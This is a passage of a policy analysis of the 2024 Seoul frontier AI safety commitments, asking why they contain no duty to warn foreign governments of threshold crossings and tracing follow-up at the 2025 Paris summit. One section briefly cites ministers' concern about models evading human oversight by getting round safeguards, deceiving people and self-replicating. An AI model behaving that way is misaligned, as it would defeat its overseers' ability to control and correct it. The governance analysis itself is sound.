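Nothing in the commitments forbids Company A from contacting the British government. They do not define "trusted actors", and the word "including" makes home governments only an example. Specialists were already using the phrase broadly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), published a month before the summit, refers to "trusted actors in government and industry". Britain's AI Safety Institute would easily qualify, as would a rival company.

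The heading above commitments VII and VIII also supports a generous reading. Its stated outcome is that companies' approaches to safety are "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments", with no mention of home governments. But a company can describe its general approach without mentioning any particular model. Some of the people whom the UK government quoted at the launch also favoured broad exchange, though they were only expressing hopes. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, hoped that companies would continue "dialogues with governments", in the plural. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wanted companies to share their experience of assessing risks so that other companies and countries would not repeat their mistakes.

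The phrase "appointed body" leaves more room for disclosure to foreign governments. It presumably refers to an agency such as a national AI safety institute, but the companies didn't restrict it to domestic ones. The US government could name the British institute as a recipient alongside its own, or all six home governments could name the same international office. Either step would give companies a recipient abroad without amending the commitments, although a home government would have to act first, and the companies would still decide what was appropriate to send.

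Under these readings, a company that wants to warn a foreign government can do so and cite the commitments in its defence. But the readings give a foreign government little help in getting a warning from a reluctant company. The company can reply that it has told the trusted actors it thought appropriate, and the government has no clause to cite against it.

### What governments promised to tell each other

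A company could also warn its home government, which could then warn other states. The governments at Seoul adopted texts of their own, but none of them obliges a government to pass on such a warning.

In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU only "note" the companies' commitments. They also say they will try to share "best practices" on safety by building networks between their safety institutes and similar bodies. They make no promise about test results or dangerous models.

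The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), comes closer. In it, the same leaders express a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. Under paragraph 2.4, these steps "may include" sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks, "as appropriate". They may also include monitoring harms and safety incidents. A government that learned of A's crossing could tell nobody without contradicting any of this. The steps are also meant to advance science, and a joint paper published the following year would serve that aim as well as a message sent the same night.

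In a step back from Bletchley, the leaders at Seoul acknowledged the earlier statement on safety testing but did not repeat its plan to share evaluation outcomes with other countries.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the third text the next day. They described the danger as a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They planned to share "best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate" through their safety institutes. An evaluation dataset is the set of questions a tester puts to a model. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda joined the statement, but under it they might receive the questions without learning how an American model had answered them.

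Even these soft intentions don't cover every company's home government. The United States, South Korea, Canada and France, which agreed to the Statement of Intent, are home to fifteen of the twenty companies. The United Arab Emirates, home to two, joined only the ministers' text. China, home to three, joined none of the governments' texts at Seoul, though it had signed the Bletchley Declaration and, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), did not rule out taking part in future. If Company C told Beijing that it had crossed a threshold, China's government would have not even a weak undertaking from Seoul to pass the news on.

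## Why the commitments contain no duty to inform foreign governments

No British, Korean or company negotiator appears to have explained publicly why the commitments provide for informing a company's home government but not foreign ones. The ministers and company executives whom the UK government quoted at the launch praised the text without raising the question. Any explanation must therefore be inferred from the wording, what the same governments did that week, and the obstacles specialists were describing at the time.

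### What is known about the drafting

Companies helped write the text. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, said the companies had established the commitments "in collaboration with" the two host governments. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the approach drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The Guardian's *What we learned from the global AI summit in South Korea* (2024) reported that negotiators had put the main agreements together before the summit began, so the bargaining took place in private and probably weeks earlier.

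Later events revealed little more. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". In reply to a freedom-of-information request, the UK government confirmed that a follow-up conference in November 2024 was held in private, mainly for signatories.

A remark by Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, comes closer to explaining the missing duty. As the summit ended, she said that companies would set "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together on thresholds "where risks become severe" (UK government press release). On this view, companies look after their own products and governments deal with one another. She did not say who would warn whom when a model reached either kind of threshold.

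The omission may also have been an oversight. The Guardian's reporter counted six agreements in less than 24 hours, and people finishing that many texts could easily have missed a gap in one of them. But the drafters defined "home governments" in a note at the end, so they were presumably aware of the distinction between home and foreign governments.

### A company pledge and the work of governments

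The simplest explanation is that the signatories were companies, and warning other states is normally a job for governments. If a San Francisco company told Kenya's health ministry that its model could help someone make a pathogen, it would be conducting American foreign policy without knowing what US officials had already told Kenya or preferred to withhold. The Seoul ministers' statement, published by the Australian government, fits this explanation because ministers recognised their own role in managing the risks of frontier models "in our respective jurisdictions". A draft or letter that expressly left foreign notice to governments would confirm it.

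For governments to pass on a warning, the company has to tell its home government, which then has to tell the others. The Seoul texts require neither step. If the negotiators had meant governments to do the warning, they would surely have wanted companies to tell their home governments promptly. Six months earlier, British officials had also seen nothing improper in companies contacting foreign governments directly, when they advised developers to inform any national or intergovernmental body with the right mandate.

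Precedent explains the missing duty less well than it first appears to, because President Biden's executive order was the only 2023 text that limited reports to the home government. The Seoul list kept the White House promise to share information but dropped its mention of governments. An earlier draft that still mentioned governments would suggest that someone removed the mention on purpose. Without such a draft, it is just as likely that the drafters cut it for length, since they shortened other items in the list too.

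The companies' own frameworks may have had more influence. A company writes its framework to govern what it does with its own models, so a text based on several of these frameworks would naturally contain a lot about thresholds and very little about informing foreign governments.

The negotiators may also have expected the safety institutes to pass information to other governments. The Guardian reported that the institutes would "begin sharing information about models", including their risks. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, treated the agreement to link the institutes as one of the summit's main achievements. A company that had briefed the American institute could then have assumed that the British one would hear about it.

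In May 2024 this would have been optimistic. Japan, South Korea and Canada had only just announced institutes of their own, according to CSIS. The British institute was further ahead, but according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let it test models before release had not given it access by late April. It could not pass on results that companies had not shared with it. This explanation would be much stronger if the Statement of Intent included a procedure for institutes to report threshold crossings to each other, but it contains none.

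### Trade secrets, export controls and dangerous details

Companies have good reasons to be careful about what they send abroad. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* notes that competitors might obtain commercial secrets, that reporting a risk might damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, and that no company wants to take these chances unless its rivals do too. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, adds that companies may regard even a model's expected capability as sensitive, because competitors could use it to judge how good the next product will be. Export-control law can also require a licence before an American company sends certain technical data to a foreigner, even an official of a friendly government.

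The companies clearly had trade secrets in mind, since commitment VII makes an exception for them. There is no comparable sign that export controls came up. Legal advice to a signatory or a lobbying letter that objected to foreign disclosure on either ground would be direct evidence of that concern.

A promise to send full test results to every government would also have been reckless, because the information itself can be dangerous. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* warns that criminals could intercept safety reports or that the intended recipients could misuse them. It therefore says a receiving government should be able to keep secrets, understand the material, and act on it impartially. It calls this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop.

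These reasons justify withholding details, but they explain much less well why there is no duty to send a bare notice. Company A could write that its model reached the company's biological threshold on 3 March, that nobody outside the company can use it, and that a decision on release will follow in May. An attacker would learn no biology from that. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a proposal on military AI, answers the secrecy objection in much the same way. Under its scheme, a state would confirm that it had carried out an internal review and disclose the conclusion, but keep the evidence secret.

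Rivals who saw even a bare notice would know roughly how capable A's next model was, and spies would know whose servers were worth breaking into. A foreign ministry might leak the notice or pass it to a favoured local company. But a home government can leak it too, and the companies accepted that possibility. Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle than it sounds. Belfield argues that giving sensitive information to governments should not raise the same concerns as a private exchange among selected competitors.

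The need for secrecy also doesn't explain why the drafters used a company's headquarters to determine which government it should inform. Where a company is based has no bearing on how well its government protects information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* had already named the British institute as a suitable recipient and suggested that developers might disclose dangerous capabilities to only some government bodies. The commitments could have taken this selective approach by naming two or three institutes.

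### Signatories from rival states

Rivalry between states probably explains more of the omission. A duty to warn every government would have required OpenAI to warn the Chinese government and Zhipu AI to warn the US government. The companies might have refused to sign, or their governments might have told them not to. The hosts badly wanted both countries' companies on the list, and they stressed in their announcement that the signatories included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates.

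In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues weighed a similar trade-off for the next meeting. They warned that "demanding too much too quickly" could put off participants, and thought that securing the existing promises might matter more than strengthening them. They wrote this eight months after Seoul, so it is evidence of how people close to the process thought about such trade-offs, not of what the negotiators said to one another.

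China's absence from the governments' texts is hard to interpret. According to CSIS, the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so its absence from the leaders' declaration may have had nothing to do with the content. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting, but China did not sign the resulting statement. That is better evidence of reluctance, although the UK government gave no reason for China not signing, and a state can decline a long statement for many reasons.

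Rivalry explains why American companies would not promise to warn China, but not why they made no promise to warn Britain, South Korea or Japan. Each company could have promised to notify the governments that its home government had approved, with one list for OpenAI and another for Zhipu. Perhaps the hosts did not want to divide foreign governments into friends and others in a document meant to show unity. The "home government" wording avoids this because it treats American and Chinese companies identically and names no country. If a draft ever appears showing that a clause about allied governments was removed at a signatory's request, it would confirm this explanation.

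### The lack of an agreed trigger

Governments at Seoul also had no shared definition of what a company would report. Ministers still planned to identify the thresholds at which risks would become severe. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* independently complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. That proposal warned that vague definitions could lead some companies to report too much, for fear of being punished for silence, and others to report too little, because they were unsure whether the law would protect them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* left open whether a report should be due on a fixed date or when a model reached a threshold, and noted that a threshold might be harder to define.

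However, a company that reaches its own threshold and cannot bring the risk back below it has already promised not to release the model, which is a much heavier consequence than having to inform a foreign government. A threshold clear enough to stop a release could also have triggered a short message. Notices from different companies would have been hard to compare, but a receiving government could have allowed for that. This explanation would be more convincing if a negotiator's notes showed that the parties had tried to agree on a reporting trigger and failed.

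The commitments probably contain no duty to inform foreign governments because the hosts wanted signatures from rival countries, started from policies the companies had already written, and left states to deal with each other. Secrecy helped shape the exceptions in commitment VII, but it was probably not the main reason for omitting a simple notice to foreign governments.

### What a duty to notify would have to specify

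A workable duty to inform must specify which event triggers it, who sends the notice, who receives it, how soon it must be sent, and what it must contain at a minimum. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* does this in a few short articles. States adopted it in Vienna in September 1986, five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in the Soviet Union. The AI column in this table is only an illustration.

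| Element | 1986 convention | A possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident that releases radioactive material, or probably will, and could affect safety in another state | A company finds that a model has reached its threshold for severe risk, or cannot rule this out |
| Sender | The state with jurisdiction or control over the facility | The company to its home government, and that government to others |
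| Recipient | States that are or may be physically affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Agencies that states have named in advance, or an international body |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" for the notice, "promptly" for the details | For example, 24 hours for each step |
| Minimum content | What happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where | The company, the kind of risk, the date, and who can use the model |

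The convention lets a state send a very short first message and explain the accident later. The state then sends whatever details it has, such as the probable cause, the size of the release and the weather forecast, and it can provide them in confidence. Each state also names a contact point that others can reach at any hour, and the IAEA passes the notice on. A government therefore doesn't have to understand an accident fully, or give up its secrets, before it raises the alarm. Company A would need the same arrangement, since it might know within a day that its model had passed 25 points but take weeks to work out why.

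The duty falls on the state rather than the power company, so a government also needs rules that make operators report to it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes such rules in the United States. A nuclear plant must notify the federal regulator within 1 to 24 hours of discovering an incident, depending on its severity. After an aircraft accident, the company must notify investigators immediately, but the first notice needs only a general description of what happened. The Seoul commitments could have included a voluntary commitment by AI companies to report incidents to their own governments, and left the duty to inform foreign governments to a treaty or a statement by governments.

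Even a well-drafted duty would have a weak point, because the sender decides whether the triggering event has occurred. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* concedes this about its own scheme. An executive that never makes the internal finding never has to notify anyone, and the notification rule cannot prevent this by itself. Company A could similarly delay recording its 30 points as a crossing, or repeat the trial until it got a more convenient result.

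Disclosure is harder to avoid when it is due at a fixed time. Belfield proposed that, before training begins, companies tell the public or trusted actors how capable they expect the model to be and whether they expect it to approach a risk threshold. Officials could then compare this forecast with the planned computing power and data, and would know when to ask for the result.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

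A threshold crossing found in a laboratory has not harmed anyone. The convention applies once an accident has released radioactive material or is likely to. Company A has only a test result. Its safeguards may work, the model may never leave its servers, and perhaps nobody will ever try to misuse it.

A closer nuclear parallel would be an engineer's discovery that a type of reactor has a dangerous flaw. The 1986 convention does not require a state to announce such a discovery. Even for nuclear accidents that don't trigger its duty to notify, it provides only that states "may notify" one another. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites both this convention and the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and notes that the latter promotes improvement through peer reviews. Someone who took the nuclear precedent literally could conclude that notice should be optional when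 a model crosses a risk threshold in the laboratory.

Other differences make notice more important for AI. Monitoring stations in Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. Foreign governments have no instrument that can detect what an unreleased AI model can do, so they depend entirely on somebody telling them. The convention also requires notice only to states that the accident may physically affect, which depends partly on wind and distance. With AI, that limit would exclude almost no one, because an attacker can use a model, or a stolen copy of its weights, from anywhere.

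These differences are a good reason to use the convention as a checklist rather than a template. Researchers who consider the IAEA itself as a model for AI are similarly cautious. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that most of their analyses stress how profoundly the nuclear and AI fields differ.

Timing is the hardest part to carry over. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes an eight-part test for whether an AI incident needs international escalation, and argues that escalation must come early enough for countries to contain the damage together. Notice that a model had crossed a risk threshold in the laboratory would come even earlier, giving governments more time to prepare but less certainty that an incident would follow.

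### The case for and against the omission

Defenders of this limit can point out that every company was free to refuse to sign. A modest text that sixteen companies accept may achieve more than a strict one that five accept, and companies in rival countries did promise to hold back dangerous models. A company is also badly placed to judge which foreign ministries will keep a secret, while its home government has diplomats and intelligence agencies to do this. And in May 2024 most governments had nobody who could have understood a notice about novice uplift.

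A duty to inform foreign governments could even have made testing worse. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* warns that some developers might test less thoroughly if the law made them reveal what they found. A voluntary promise would probably have a weaker effect, but a company would still have an obvious reason not to look for bad results if it expected dozens of governments to hear about them.

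Critics of the omission begin with the fact that the harm could fall on other countries. An epidemic that began with the help of A's model could reach Nairobi within days. The leaders at Seoul recognised that "all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI", and Lee said that no single country or company could ensure safety alone. Each country also has to do much of the preparation itself, because Washington cannot do it for Kenya. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests that a government warned early can assess the likely impact and secure weak points, and Belfield mentions getting cybersecurity teams and the police ready.

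*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues on legal grounds that, under the human right to life, a state must address threats that arise on its territory and endanger people in another country, including threats from AI. This duty would fall on governments, so the argument does not show that companies must inform foreign governments. But a company's home government can hardly address a threat it does not know about, and the commitments do not ensure that it will find out in time.

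The gap has had practical consequences for countries with no claim of their own to be informed. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee wrote to the government to ask which reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Britain could not have relied on being OpenAI's home government, because OpenAI is American.

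The defence is persuasive against a duty on every company to brief every government, but much less so against a smaller duty for each company to promptly tell its home government, which would then pass a short notice to others. Officials would have handled the diplomacy, and the details could have stayed secret. The companies would have had little extra work, because they had already promised to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. Governments could have used the declaration they issued the same day to commit to passing on the notices. China was not part of that declaration and might not have passed on notices from Zhipu, but the arrangement would have covered most of the companies that signed the commitments.

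The drafters could have reused wording from commitment II, which says a company's thresholds should align with "relevant international agreements" that its home government has joined. Commitment VII, on disclosure, has no similar wording. If the United States joined a treaty on notifying other countries about dangerous models, Company A's pledge would tie its thresholds, but not its reporting, to that treaty. One more sentence in commitment VII would have required nothing new of the companies in May 2024, when no such treaty existed, and would have let governments add the missing duty later without asking the companies to sign again.

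## From Seoul to Paris: the February 2025 deadline and the summit that did not take it up

Governments had their first chance to add the missing duty at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, nearly nine months after Seoul. The companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the summit, and most published something. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU had hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds ready before it began, but they have made no joint proposal public. The statement that governments signed in Paris contains nothing about thresholds or the companies' deadline.

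### The ministers' plan for shared thresholds

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers at the AI Seoul Summit said they would work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". They would also define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit.

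They had already named two such capabilities. The first was the ability to help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, with chemical or biological weapons or their delivery. An uplift trial like Company A's tests part of this ability. The second was a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples included getting round safeguards, deceiving people, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model copies and changes itself without anyone's explicit permission.

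Evading oversight is the harder of the two to turn into a threshold. Testers have to find out not only what a model can do when asked but also what it tends to do when nobody is watching, which a trial with novices can't measure. The ministers noted the need for more data on models that act with a high degree of independence.

Like the companies' commitments, the ministers' statement did not settle whether to measure a model with its safeguards on or off. The words "absent appropriate mitigations" suggest measuring with them off, in which case Companies A and B would both have recorded a crossing and officials in another country could have compared the two. But the statement also listed "implemented safeguards" among the possible criteria for assessing risk, so somebody would still have had to decide which measurement counted.

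The ministers didn't say what should happen when a model reached a shared threshold, or who should be told. They also didn't make anyone responsible for writing the proposals. Still, the group was promising for this purpose because it included every home government except China's.

### What became of the plan

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, did most of the visible work. Between August and October 2024 it held a public consultation alongside the expert survey by Schuett and colleagues. In *Seeking your views*, the OECD asked, among other things, what requirements to impose on systems that exceed a threshold. A duty to notify other governments would have been a natural answer.

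The survey results came too late to be of much use to ministers. Researchers presented preliminary findings to an OECD expert group in November 2024, according to a meeting summary by the OECD (2025). Schuett and colleagues published the full survey in August 2025, six months after the summit, and wrote that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

*AI risk thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposed a more modest step. Countries would use the Paris summit to agree on what they would do over the following months, beginning with standardised thresholds for advanced AI. Governments could have agreed to this without having any numerical thresholds ready.

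The OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute organised a two-hour discussion on 7 February at a university outside Paris. The programme, in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), lists speakers from the British institute, the EU's AI Office, Google DeepMind, Meta and the OECD's own nuclear agency, but no ministers. The organisers hoped to promote "shared understanding" and, ultimately, more international consensus, but they had no text for anyone to adopt.

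The participants were far from agreeing on thresholds, judging by the summary in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They compared AI with aviation, where the American regulator limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. Several thought a similar figure for AI would be very hard to set, because the models are new, keep changing and have many uses. Others replied that the nuclear industry had also been new when people began discussing thresholds for it. There was more agreement about which dangers to cover, since developers often set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy.

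Three days before the summit opened, specialists from the governments and companies closest to the subject had no common threshold and no common response if one was crossed. Governments may have exchanged a proposal privately, but none has surfaced. The AI newsletter Transformer reproduced a draft of the summit statement, dated 30 January, in *Leaked* and pointed out that thresholds were "entirely absent" and that there was no roadmap for developing them later.

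This was partly because the science is difficult, but politics was probably the bigger reason. The "ambition" had no author and no secretariat, so it was easy for new governments to drop, and two of the governments that mattered most had changed since Seoul. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris meeting.

### Which companies met the deadline

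The companies' promise was easier to check, because anyone could see whether a framework had been published. Neither government that hosted the Seoul summit appears to have published a list of who had complied, but The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, did. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker graded the sixteen original signatories against a deadline of 10 February 2025. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the commitment. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

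The tracker assessed whether a company had publicly done each of the things it promised. It also assessed the quality of the company's policy as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. Quality is a matter of judgment, so the letter grades are best read as one critic's opinion. The Midas Project found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, though it credited several with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons.

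CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* was more positive and reported that many signatories had complied. The two accounts are compatible, because more companies will pass a test of whether they published a framework than a test of whether its contents meet the commitments.

METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025 and still twelve in its December 2025 survey. In its list of policies, METR also distinguishes companies that had published nothing from two that had published other kinds of documents. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without setting out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for "on-device" AI, which runs on the user's own phone or computer.

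| Home country | Framework published | Document of another kind | Nothing published |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google (as Google DeepMind), Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
| China | – | – | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung | – |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | – | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | – | – |
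| France | – | – | Mistral AI |
| Total | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Six of the original sixteen signatories are in the last two columns, probably the same six that The Midas Project gave failing grades in February. The other two companies in those columns, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined only days before the summit and had little time to write anything before it, but by December they had had ten months.

Nine of the twelve frameworks are American. An official in Nairobi could read which risks OpenAI considered intolerable, but could not find this out for Mistral or any of the Chinese signatories. Mistral's lack of a framework was especially awkward for France, because Mistral was its only signatory and France was about to host the summit at which the frameworks were due.

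By the end of 2025, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had at least indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The index's reviewers gave the company a D- for safety frameworks.

By July 2026 the reviewers were at least as worried about the companies that had published frameworks as about those that had not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company's framework a grade above B- and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Mistral was one of three companies with a failing grade overall.

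### A summit about investment and access

France, with India as co-chair, planned a different kind of meeting from the previous two. The Bletchley summit was capped at 100 people from 30 countries, by CSIS's count, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The programme had five tracks: public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. A month before the summit, Dennis and colleagues still expected safety to be a core part of the trust track.

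Investment announcements got most of the attention. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion fund for Europe. Macron promoted France's spare electricity to investors with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". Nine governments, including those of France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also founded a platform for public-interest AI to support open data, models and tools for public use.

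The official programme had no slot for follow-up from the companies, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for RUSI, the London defence institute. The companies' frameworks had to be discussed elsewhere. Another RUSI commentary, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, describes presentations that participating organisations hastily arranged in hotels around the city. According to CSIS, the companies that had complied used the stage to show new products and talk about innovation.

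The International AI Safety Report also received little attention at the summit. About a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had contributed to this review of the science. They released it shortly before the summit, as the Seoul ministers had hoped. Banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", but the organisers put the discussion of the report in a back room.

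The organisers had reasons for all this. The Centre for Future Generations reported that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, wanted to "move to concrete actions" and away from more voluntary commitments. According to Transformer, she also described catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". France wanted to include countries that the earlier summits had left out, many of which were presumably more worried about having too little AI than about AI being too capable. France did not oppose regulation as such. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," Macron said, in a remark that eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* quoted from the BBC.

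Critics thought France had wasted the meeting. The newsletter Transformer complained in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises and "ignored them entirely". The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the summit statement's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

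The critics are right about the deadline. Even if the organisers doubted that AI would ever threaten humanity, they could have asked the twenty companies whether they had published the document that was due. Reading out the list would have taken ten minutes and would have been a concrete action. France had also agreed in Seoul that a model might help terrorists make biological weapons, which is a much more ordinary fear than AI threatening humanity.

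But Ó hÉigeartaigh goes too far when he writes that the organisers "excised" the discussion of risk. The thresholds event on 7 February was an official side event, and the chair of the summit's working group on safety helped to open it. The subject was on the programme, but it was discussed away from the people who could have committed their governments to anything.

### The fifth paragraph

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers the earlier summits in one short paragraph, the fifth of six. There, governments praise the Bletchley and Seoul meetings as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and write, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The rest of the paragraph concerns trust in AI, the risks to "information integrity" (roughly, false and misleading content)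 and further work on transparency.

In diplomatic language, to note something is to acknowledge it without endorsing it. The leaders at Seoul had used the same verb about the same commitments, which was reasonable on the day the companies made them. By February 2025, governments had a record to review. They could have welcomed the frameworks that existed, asked about the missing ones, or invited somebody to report back in a year. They did none of this, nor did they criticize any company that had missed the deadline.

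The plan to develop shared thresholds also lapsed. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had made it, 21 signed the Paris statement, but they neither renewed the plan nor explained what had happened to it.

The statement also names no one to receive warnings from companies or governments about dangerous models. The closest candidates are in the fourth paragraph, where participants reaffirmed their commitment to start two United Nations projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. Both could discuss threshold crossings in general terms, but neither was designed to relay an urgent message from a company to a health ministry. "AI transparency" might be read broadly enough to cover such messages, but governments didn't specify what work they meant by it or who would do it.

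### Who signed

CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories. The official list also includes international organisations, research institutes and a few others, such as the AI platform Hugging Face. Five of the six home governments signed.

| Home government | Companies in the Seoul commitments | Joined the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds | Signed the Paris statement |
|---|---|---|---|
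| United States | 11 | Yes | No |
| China | 3 | No | Yes |
| South Korea | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The United States had signed at Seoul but did not sign in Paris, while China signed only in Paris. The countries that signed in Paris were therefore home to only nine of the twenty companies, which had published three of the twelve frameworks. Without the United States, even a strong statement would have had little effect on most frontier models.

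Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the American government gave no immediate reason for staying out. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral institutions and the references to diversity, inclusivity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety", and warned other countries against burdensome regulation. Nothing suggests the United States refused because the text was too weak on dangerous models.

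Britain's stated reason sounds almost the opposite. A government spokesperson said that the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". British officials didn't specify which questions they meant, but one could well have been which governments should learn that a model can help someone build a weapon.

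Campos and Touzet thought Britain's decision not to sign could show a willingness to defend the work begun at Bletchley. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer before the summit that if the Americans declined to sign, Britain should strongly consider doing the same. Alex Norris, a British minister, denied that the government had sided with the United States. Britain might have been holding out for a stronger text, but there is no public sign that it asked in Paris for a review of the Seoul commitments, which it had helped to write.

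China gave up very little by signing, since it only took note of voluntary commitments that three Chinese companies had already made. It also announced a new body in answer to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, according to CSIS, although this body works differently from the American and British institutes. It could eventually send or receive warnings, but in February 2025 no agreement required it to do either.

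Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had attended both earlier summits, are also missing from the list. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several countries from the Bletchley process had refused to sign. But absence from the list is weak evidence of refusal, and the French presidency said more countries might add their names in the hours after the event.

### Whether anyone proposed a duty to warn

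In Paris, nobody appears to have proposed a duty to inform foreign governments, so there was none to reject. The best evidence is that the statement's fifth paragraph is the same, word for word, in the draft of 30 January, in a copy that the Council of the European Union (2025) circulated on 7 February, and in the final text. This means nobody cut a clause about warnings from that paragraph in the last twelve days. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the EU's member states endorsed the statement on the evening of 6 February, four days before their leaders arrived at the summit.

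Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported on 4 February that the organisers seemed to be scaling back their ambitions on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance. The drafts also gave the UN a larger role and the OECD a smaller one, although the OECD had done most of the work on thresholds. Older drafts might have included a line on thresholds or warnings that was later cut, but Hersey mentions neither subject.

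American pressure doesn't explain the gap well either. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported during the summit that the United States had insisted on a text without references to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The references to the environment and the UN stayed in, and existential risk was already missing from the draft of 30 January. None of the reported demands concerned telling other governments about test results.

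The people pressing France to do more on safety weren't asking for a duty to warn. Dennis and colleagues wanted more Chinese signatories and progress reports on the frameworks. The Centre for Future Generations wanted shared thresholds. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI complained that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk", a complaint broad enough to include the lack of a duty to warn.

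The countries with the most to gain from a duty to warn didn't publicly ask for one either. Of the 57 states on the official list, 52 are home to none of the twenty companies, so France had brought together the duty's natural supporters. But few of them had an AI safety institute that could have explained why it mattered, and much of the summit was about how they could get more AI.

A formal proposal might well have failed. Jessica Galissaire, an expert, told Euronews (2025) that when so many countries draft a text together, the smallest common denominator often produces "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". A duty to warn would have had to satisfy China and France, and it would have been of little use without the United States.

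Because governments left the duty to inform unaddressed rather than voting it down, its opponents had no precedent to cite at the next summit, in India. After Paris, no government was on record against telling its neighbours that a model had crossed a threshold. But no government had stated its objections either, so supporters of the duty had nothing specific to answer or negotiate over.

The event on 7 February came closest to the subject that week. Afterwards, the organisers' list of open questions included "What actions should be taken if thresholds are crossed?" They asked anyone working on an answer to email the British technology department.

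## What the companies' safety frameworks say about thresholds, stopping and telling governments

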